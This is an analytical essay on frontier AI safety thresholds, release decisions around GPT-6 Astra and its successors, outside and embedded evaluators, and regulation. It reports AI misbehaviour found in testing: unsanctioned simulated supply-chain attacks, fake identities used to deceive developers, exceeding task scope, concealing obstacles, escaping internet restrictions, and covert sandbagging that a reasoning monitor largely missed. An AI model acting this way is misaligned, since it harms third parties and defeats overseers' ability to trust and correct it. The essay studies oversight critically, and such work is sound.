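OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical in cybersecurity. The first is that the model can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws nobody has reported) in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. An expert can check whether an exploit works, but people can disagree about how many systems are "many" and which ones are "hardened".

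OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of laboratory knowledge, each with what OpenAI calls an indicative threshold, and GPT-6 Astra exceeded three of them. OpenAI suspected that two of the tests had become too easy to be informative, but it treated the model as High as a precaution and noted that laboratory trials might change this conclusion. It also counted refusals as correct answers. A model may know an answer that it refuses to give, so this scoring gives a cautious upper estimate of what the model knows.

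Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is significant help with known weapons, and CB-2 is help with novel ones that could do far more damage. Nobody can run an experiment that directly shows whether a model has reached CB-2, so Anthropic has to infer this from partial tests and experts' opinions. For AI research, Anthropic asks whether models have caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

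That test contains a number but is still hard to apply, because nobody observes how fast the company would have progressed without the models. A twofold speed-up means making a year's progress at that pace in six months. If the company also doubles its staff and computing power in the same year, progress might double with no help from AI. To make the threshold falsifiable, Anthropic would need to fix a measure of progress, a baseline and a period in advance. Surveys of its own researchers would be a poor substitute, for the reasons METR gave in its review of Anthropic's report on automated research.

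The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without added protections. DeepMind runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds meant to trigger before a model reaches one of these levels. Once a model has reached one, an internal governance body must judge the safety case adequate before general release.

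| Threshold | What a test can measure | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Whether an exploit works without human help | What counts as "many" and "hardened" |
| OpenAI, High in biology | Scores on four tests | Whether the scores mean real help for a novice |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Test scores, and trials with novices | What counts as significant help |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Performance on parts of the work | Whether the parts add up to a novel weapon |
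| Anthropic, AI research | The pace of progress | What the pace would have been without AI |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | Whether a score passes an alert threshold | Whether the model has reached the level itself |

All these thresholds are about what a model can do. A company can still release a model that reaches one, but it must add protections, and the release then depends on whether those protections are good enough. OpenAI's framework is much vaguer about what counts as good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon after the framework appeared, objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify the level of assurance required, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The equivalent in the refund agent's table would be to replace the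 three rows with "release if the controls are sufficient".

### GPT-6 Astra: Critical, and released with limits

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might reach the Critical level and paused parts of its work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities. OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September and released the model two days later.

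The evidence for the classification was strong because a single success proves an ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. While working on them, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI chose the more cautious classification, although one could argue that these examples are too few to count as "many" critical systems.

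Outside tests mostly agree. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the success rate on easy challenges involving real attack tasks rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model, to 63% for Astra. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which used a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A set-up error had given the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so the result doesn't show that they could have broken in from outside.

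OpenAI restricted the model by limiting who can use which functions. With ordinary access, Astra completes 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit (code that shows a flaw is real). With Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders, it completes 92%, according to the system card. Like the refund agent's 20-dollar cap, this restriction leaves the model's ability unchanged but keeps most users from reaching the dangerous part of it.

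The release also required OpenAI to show that Astra had no tendency to attack third parties on its own, as the company's agents had done in July. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the July attack, and added "honeypots", decoy targets that a model has no permission to touch. Without safeguards intervening, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the decoys in 56% of tests simulating the original set-up, while Astra never did. OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model to date.

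AISI found the opposite ranking. Before the release, it tested Astra in cyber evaluations where a language model simulated the computers and the internet. It had switched off the classifiers that block harmful cyber activity. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants harmful code in software that other people install. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out such attacks without being asked and created fake identities to deceive software developers.

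| Model | OpenAI: went for a decoy | AISI: completed a supply-chain attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | not reported | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

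Both results can be correct, because the tests used different targets and instructions. The most likely explanation is that Astra had learned to leave one kind of target alone but had not learned the general rule. OpenAI modelled its test closely on a known incident, and developers who have just fixed a fault tend to test for that fault. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Evaluation awareness could also explain the difference. AISI names it as the main limitation of its own results, and it could have made the 29.2% too high or too low.

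The 29.2% result refutes any claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope in general, and it casts doubt on the claim that Astra does so better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It does not estimate what happens in live use, where the classifiers are on and a monitor can stop the model. It is much harder to say whether the result should have stopped the release. OpenAI probably knew of the problem when it went ahead, since Transformer's coverage of the launch already mentioned AISI findings from an environment like those behind the summer's incidents. But *Path to Astra* gives no rate of unauthorised attacks at which OpenAI would have held the model back, so supporters and critics of the release have no number agreed beforehand to settle whether the safeguards cover the problem.

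That argument depends heavily on the monitor, and the system card contains a warning about it. OpenAI told Astra to deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing this covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the result isn't evidence that it would underperform unprompted. But the result does weaken every verdict based on a low score, including the one that put Astra below High in self-improvement. It doesn't weaken the Critical classification, because a model can't fake a working exploit.

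### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but called off the release on 28 September because the model didn't reliably stay within the scope of its tasks or report its actions honestly. Mint adds that it sometimes went ahead without asking the user for permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

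The OpenAI statements reported by Rai, Mint and Bloomberg include no numerical pass mark, though OpenAI may have had one internally. Jain also spoke of a trade-off, since GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. A model that tries harder to finish is probably more likely to exceed its permissions, which is a reason to set a separate limit for each behaviour, as the shop does for unauthorised refunds and refused valid requests.

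The decision was costly, and OpenAI deserves credit for showing that it will hold back a finished product. The decision rested on honesty and obedience, which are not among the three capabilities in the Preparedness Framework. The framework had already permitted the release of a model at the Critical level, and it did so again in October with GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller relative. OpenAI released Terra to paying ChatGPT users at half the price of its predecessor. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI reported that Terra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to admit what had blocked its work. This compares Terra with an older model, so it doesn't show what standard OpenAI required for release either.

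On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems in September, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions. Training had only recently resumed by the November release, with internet access cut off. The new model's system card has a section called "Blocker Deception", so OpenAI measures whether the model is honest about obstacles. According to the card's summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

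That is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The decisions may be perfectly consistent. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been far worse, or its trouble with scope may have been decisive. But an outsider can't distinguish a model that improved enough to clear a fixed bar from a bar that moved. If OpenAI had published something like "the model conceals a known obstacle in fewer than 1 in 200 reports" in September, anyone could have checked it against the November card. (The figure is invented.)

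The GPT-6.2 card also reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. thezvi argues that if scores stay similar while models recognise the tests more often, OpenAI is losing ground. The scores alone can't support that conclusion, but the argument is a good reason not to treat "similar to GPT-6 Astra" as proof of similar behaviour in use.

### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

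A clear threshold is binding only if the consequence of crossing it is also fixed. Anthropic's scaling policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for a model's abilities. Anthropic dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic gave several reasons. If one developer stops while less careful ones carry on, the less careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. A single company may not be able to achieve some of the protections that the old policy required for very capable models. Anthropic also argued that evaluation science often can't establish clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold.

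The first reason is the strongest and may be correct, but every developer can use it. If each company will stop only when it is well ahead, at most one can stop at any given time, and it may not agree that it is ahead. The condition is also hard to test, because no company can measure its lead over models that its rivals haven't released.

The last reason, that a result can be unclear, is a good argument for a middle row in the table, with a restriction and a further test. The refund agent's rule has such a row. It is a weaker argument for removing the bottom row, as Anthropic did. Anthropic could answer that the shop's further test costs 4,250 dollars and takes days, while a test that would settle whether a model can help design a novel weapon may not exist. Without such a test, a model placed in the middle row would have to stay there, which would amount to a pause.

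Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Writing this exception down in advance is better than inventing one under pressure, because readers can at least ask which competitor's model triggered it. But the company that wants to use the exception also judges whether overall risk has increased.

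The same test score can thus lead to a pause under one version of a policy and no pause under the next. The refund claim has the same weakness. Its eighth part says that an employee approves every refund if the agent fails, but the committee could delete that sentence the day after a bad result. Committing to a consequence requires someone outside the company who can object to changes, or at least a dated copy that makes them visible. Anthropic changed its policy publicly, so critics could see what it had given up. It would have been harder to catch a company that kept the pledge on paper but ignored it.

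### How much room to leave for judgement

OpenAI made some of its best decisions in 2026 on grounds that a mechanical rule would have missed. It slowed work on Astra when it thought the model *might* be Critical, weeks before it had proof, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over behaviour that its main framework doesn't list. Rules also become outdated. Two of the four biology tests had probably stopped being informative by the time Astra took them, but a rule based on their scores would still have bound the committee. A fixed pass mark also gives engineers a target, and they may learn to reach it without fixing the fault.

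The main objection to relying on judgment is that the people deciding have a product to sell and judge after seeing the results. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, as Bloomberg notes. This doesn't show that the decision was wrong, but it does mean that "we judged it safe enough" is weak evidence from someone with so much to gain, and that each small concession is easy to defend separately. A written rule also protects the engineer who has to deliver bad news a week before a launch, because she can point to a number that her managers signed.

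Both arguments leave room for discretion to be more cautious. Anyone on the committee should be able to add caution quickly by giving a short written reason, as in the top row of the refund agent's table. Relaxing the rule should take longer and leave a fuller record. But too much caution also does harm. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work defending computer systems. Delays therefore also need written reasons, so that someone can later count how many were worthwhile.

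Suppose the agent has 7 unauthorised refunds in its test, and the shop has to withhold it. Then half the customer service staff fall ill in December, and customers are waiting ten days for their money. The managing director overrides the rule and lets the agent pay up to 20 dollars for 30 days. Her record has four entries:

- the result she is overriding: 7 failures in 3,000 tasks;
- her reason: the waiting times, which nobody considered when writing the rule;
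- what she expects: about 40 unauthorised refunds, at a cost of at most 800 dollars;
- what would end the exception early: the 60th unauthorised refund.

The expected number, about 39, is the test's rate of 7 in 3,000 applied to the roughly 16,500 small requests the agent would handle in those 30 days. The last two entries make the override itself a falsifiable claim. If the 60th bad refund arrives in the second week, the director was wrong, and the agent stops without another meeting.

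She will probably be tempted to do this often, because the table shows that withholding the agent costs far more in wages each week than the refunds it gets wrong. If she overrides the rule three quarters in a row and her forecasts hold up each time, the limit of 1 in 1,000 is probably too strict for this shop. The committee should then change the limit openly, before the next test.

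## Let outsiders check the claim and the decision

So far, everyone who has checked the refund agent works for the shop. The bank that handles the shop's card payments may also want to know whether fewer than 1 request in 1,000 ends in an unauthorised refund, and it has no reason to take the managing director's word for it. The bank needs six things to be able to refute the claim.

| What the bank needs | What could happen without it |
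|---|---|
| The claim and pass mark, as written before testing | After 4 unauthorised refunds, the shop says it had always allowed 5 |
| The system version | The bank tests Build 3.2 while customers are using Build 3.3 |
| Access to the agent with its real tools and limits | The bank tests a demonstration that behaves better than the agent |
| Raw results, including excluded runs | The shop has labelled some bad refunds as technical errors |
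| Freedom to publish | The bank finds 12 bad refunds and can't warn anyone |
| Time before release | The bank finds the fault after customers have found it |

The first takes almost no work, because the shop only has to send the bank a dated copy of its decision table before testing. The last two cost the most, since a bad report or a month's delay can reduce the shop's sales.

### What an evaluator should report

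The bank's report also has to let other people judge the bank's work. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is part of a series by the international network that published advice on benchmark testing in July. It recommends that evaluators report at least the purpose of the test and the use it applies to, the method, the system's version and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. In its example of uncertainty, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on similar questions is 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better.

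This minimum list doesn't include the pass mark. An evaluator could report all five items and readers still couldn't tell which result would have counted against the system. OpenAI comes closer in its advice on outside evaluations, where it says the most useful reports specify the claim the test was designed for.

Some details should stay private. The Canadian guidance recommends withholding dangerous data, attack methods that would help criminals, and enough test questions to keep them out of later models' training data. It suggests giving trusted bodies more detail than the public, and developers whatever they need to fix a fault. If the shop published all 3,000 test requests, fraudsters would learn which tricks it checks for. The shop could instead give the bank the full set and publish a description with a few invented examples.

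Readers then have to take part of the report on trust, but the evaluator can tell them which part. For its review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each place where this private material influenced its conclusions.

### Access is not evidence

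The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) expresses an objection to the new enthusiasm for letting outsiders in. An evaluator with access has no evidence until she has used that access to run a check that the claim could have failed.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that outsiders can have access to a lot of material without getting reliable evidence from it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent two days at OpenAI's offices, then four more on later visits. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said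 that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. In a case like this, the evaluators could plant a few known incidents in the records and count how many the agents find.

Evaluators also often have too little time before a release. Several have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of an outside evaluation, which says that evaluators often need at least 20 business days. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule, then got only four days.

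Even with enough time, a test may predict real behaviour poorly. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR that it is hard to say at any given time whether the evaluations are sufficient, though he counts them among the best evidence the industry has. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that evaluators are losing the ability to observe models without the models detecting it. That problem is probably the best argument for access, because someone inside the company can read records of the model's ordinary work, not just test results.

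Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. METR said in one report that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It otherwise takes no payment from them, but it shares a building with some of their staff, and some of its people have close friends or relatives at the companies. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will usually have met.

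A conflict of interest does less damage when the result that would refute the claim is fixed in advance. Suppose a friend of the shop's engineers reports no unauthorised refunds in 3,000 tasks. The bank can check that count against the payment records, but it could not check a report that the agent is "well aligned" in the same way.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators can observe a model during training, speak to staff, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments.

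Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, drew criticism. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

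The second arrangement is much closer to what an outsider needs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR may question these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

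These terms apply to the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which currently include SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also decides which tier each evaluator enters, so a company that wanted to keep a review quiet could put a difficult evaluator in the lowest one.

OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the four claims Apollo will assess. The claims concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to work covertly against its developer. The table's second and third columns give one possible result that would refute each claim and a difficulty with it.

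| Claim | What could refute it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivize subversion | Training records in which a model earned a reward for evading a safeguard | How much reward counts as an incentive? |
| Strong evaluations and attacks by testers do not elicit subversion | One test in which the model subverts a safeguard | Weak tests would leave the claim standing |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One attempt in the records | The records may be incomplete |
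| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Planted examples that the monitor misses | "Detectable" needs a rate |

This list is good by the standards of most safety announcements, because evidence could count against every item. The last claim already looks doubtful for GPT-6 Astra, because a monitor that read the model's reasoning missed most of its deliberate errors.

The other three engagements are narrower or less independent. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a scope that OpenAI concedes is smaller than METR had proposed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce won't be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training,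 mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that thezvi compares to contract work. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

In an NPR report, also published by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI may redact confidential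 information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Employees may be reluctant to speak anyway. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. As for the limits on access, OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

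### What the rules require

The companies made these promises voluntarily, so they can narrow them. Formal rules are harder to narrow, but most require a document or a process and let the developer set the pass mark.

| Rule | Testable claim | Test | Outside check | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | No | Yes, including adversarial testing | Recommended | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules |
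| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Partly: measurable risk levels set by the developer | Yes | Expected, with exceptions | The developer undertakes not to release the model until it judges the risk acceptable |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Partly: thresholds in the developer's own published framework | The developer assesses catastrophic risks | Not required, but the developer must disclose any | Fines of up to 1 million dollars per violation, including for breaking its own framework |
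| White House accord (voluntary) | No | Monitoring of abilities and behaviour | Yes, by "an independent external auditor or evaluator" | No legal penalty |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and resembles California's law. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

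Under a law like California's, a shop could be fined for ignoring its own decision table but not for writing a table that every agent passes. This gives a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague thresholds, because it is hard to show that the company broke them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a single document designed to meet both California's act and the EU code. If regulators want testable claims, they probably have to require frameworks to state a refuting result and a consequence for each threshold.

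The White House accord is the only rule in the table that calls for an outside check without exceptions, but it does not define the check's scope. OpenAI has presented its November assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. thezvi finds it plausible that they satisfy the accord, even though they fall well short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

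The main legal change since October is California's November lawsuit against OpenAI, reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order a company to hand over records that no evaluator was allowed to see, but usually only after the harm has occurred.

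### A law of evaluation

A buyer can demand evidence before anything goes wrong, if the contract allows it. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) opens with a prominent law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product. The vendor removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations, so the school may have been the first customer to read the clause and object.

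A US federal agency would have had rules to rely on. White House guidance from April 2025 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI under realistic conditions before using it, assess its costs and risks in writing, have someone independent within the agency review the assessment, and keep monitoring the system. Agencies must also make sure their contracts don't prevent such testing.

Ho and colleagues argue that older public law already supplies much of the authority for evaluating AI properly. They draw on three models:

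- The Government Performance and Results Act makes agencies set performance goals and report whether they met them. An agency could set a maximum error rate for an AI system in the same way.
- The Evidence Act makes agencies plan evaluations of their programmes, which could include a randomised trial of an AI system.
- Procurement law lets a buyer define the quality it is paying for and check what it receives. The 2025 guidance calls for surveillance plans with measurable outcomes.

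The third model would suit the shop best. The shop could put the eight-part refund claim into the vendor's contract, along with the right to test each version and a refund of the licence fee if the agent fails. A vendor that wants the sale then has a reason to accept a result that refutes the claim.

Ho and colleagues identify independence and resources as the central problems. A reviewer inside an agency may answer to the same managers who chose the system, and a randomised trial costs money that many agencies haven't set aside. The proposal's reach is also limited if it relies on purchasing, because an agency can refuse to buy a dangerous model but the developer can still release it to everyone else.

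### Who should decide on release

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, written the day after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Jackson (2026) gave the company credit but argued that it should never have been the one deciding. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to secure its models, and it had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Any developer also has a strong financial reason to release its best model, and even if one company is careful, its rivals may not be. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough.

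There is a serious case for leaving the decision with developers. The website The State of AI sets out several of the arguments, though it rejects the conclusion. There is no agreed method for certifying what a model can do. Each additional organisation that holds a working cyberattack could leak it. No body accredits the assessors, and standards take years to write while new models appear within weeks. Developers also know their own systems best and can act on a suspicion, as OpenAI did when it slowed work on GPT-6 Astra before it had proof of the danger.

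The site replies that the criteria auditors use to check companies' data security didn't exist either until somebody wrote them. Governments can also build expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra carrying out simulated attacks of a kind that OpenAI's own test had missed. The institute had tested the model before release, but it published this result more than three weeks afterwards and had no power to delay the launch.

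Uncertainty about the tests is a weak argument for leaving the release decision to either the developer or a regulator. If tests can't establish whether a model is safe, the developer's judgment is unreliable too, and the developer gains more than a regulator does when an unsafe model is approved by mistake.

One compromise would divide the decision. The developer writes the claim and proposes a pass mark, a public body approves the pass mark and the consequences before testing, and an outside evaluator runs the test. The public body could block a release only after a failed or inconclusive result, and it would have to decide by a fixed date. This would make it harder for a company to change the pass mark or for an official to delay a product out of excessive caution. It would work only for testable dangers, and it would need better-funded evaluators than exist today.

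### When a measure stops working

If a company must reach a pass mark before it can sell its product, it has a reason to tailor the product to the test. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger, Issues in Science and Technology) applies Goodhart's observation that a measure tends to fail once it becomes a target. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. An AI model may learn to do something similar without anyone intending it.

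Most models don't learn permanently from a test while taking it, so Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger go too far when they suggest that a model adapts immediately while evaluators are testing it. Scores usually lose their meaning because developers train on leaked questions or keep choosing the version that scores best. An outside evaluator can make both harder by keeping its questions secret.

Their remedies are still useful. They include using several separate measures instead of one combined score, checking regularly that each measure still tracks what it was meant to, and setting an expiry date for every major evaluation framework. For the refund agent, the bank could keep 3,000 requests of its own and replace them each quarter. It could also write down what would show that the test no longer works, such as two versions in a year that pass it and then exceed 1 in 1,000 in live use.

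They also object to oversight built around a predetermined number, because it can't adapt when the number turns out to be a poor guide. This objection applies directly to pass marks, but the shop only has to keep its number fixed for one decision and can choose a better one before the next test. In their own example from medicine, which works much like this, the maker of an AI-enabled medical device writes down in advance which changes it will make to the device and how it will validate them.

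### What nobody can verify

Some researchers are developing cryptographic and statistical methods that would let a company prove a specific claim without opening its system to outsiders. It might prove, for example, that the build its customers use is the one that passed the test. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, argue that these methods depend on unexamined assumptions about how to turn a governance problem into a computation. A dishonest developer can exploit these assumptions, and people may then trust the process more than they should.

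Relying on falsifiable claims carries a related risk. If the bank accepts only claims it can verify, the shop will offer the ones that are easiest to prove. The bank may then be very sure that Build 3.2 paid no unauthorised refunds in 3,000 tasks, but never ask whether elderly customers give up because they can't upload a photograph of a broken kettle.

Verification is still worthwhile, because proof of the version would prevent a real form of cheating. Paris and colleagues themselves call for rigorous technical and non-technical checks. The bank could read a sample of complaints, talk to the shop's employees, and list the questions that no test has addressed. Employees help evaluators find their blind spots, as Von Arx told NPR, so OpenAI's limits on whom assessors may talk to are a serious weakness, even if each of Apollo's four claims gets a fair test.
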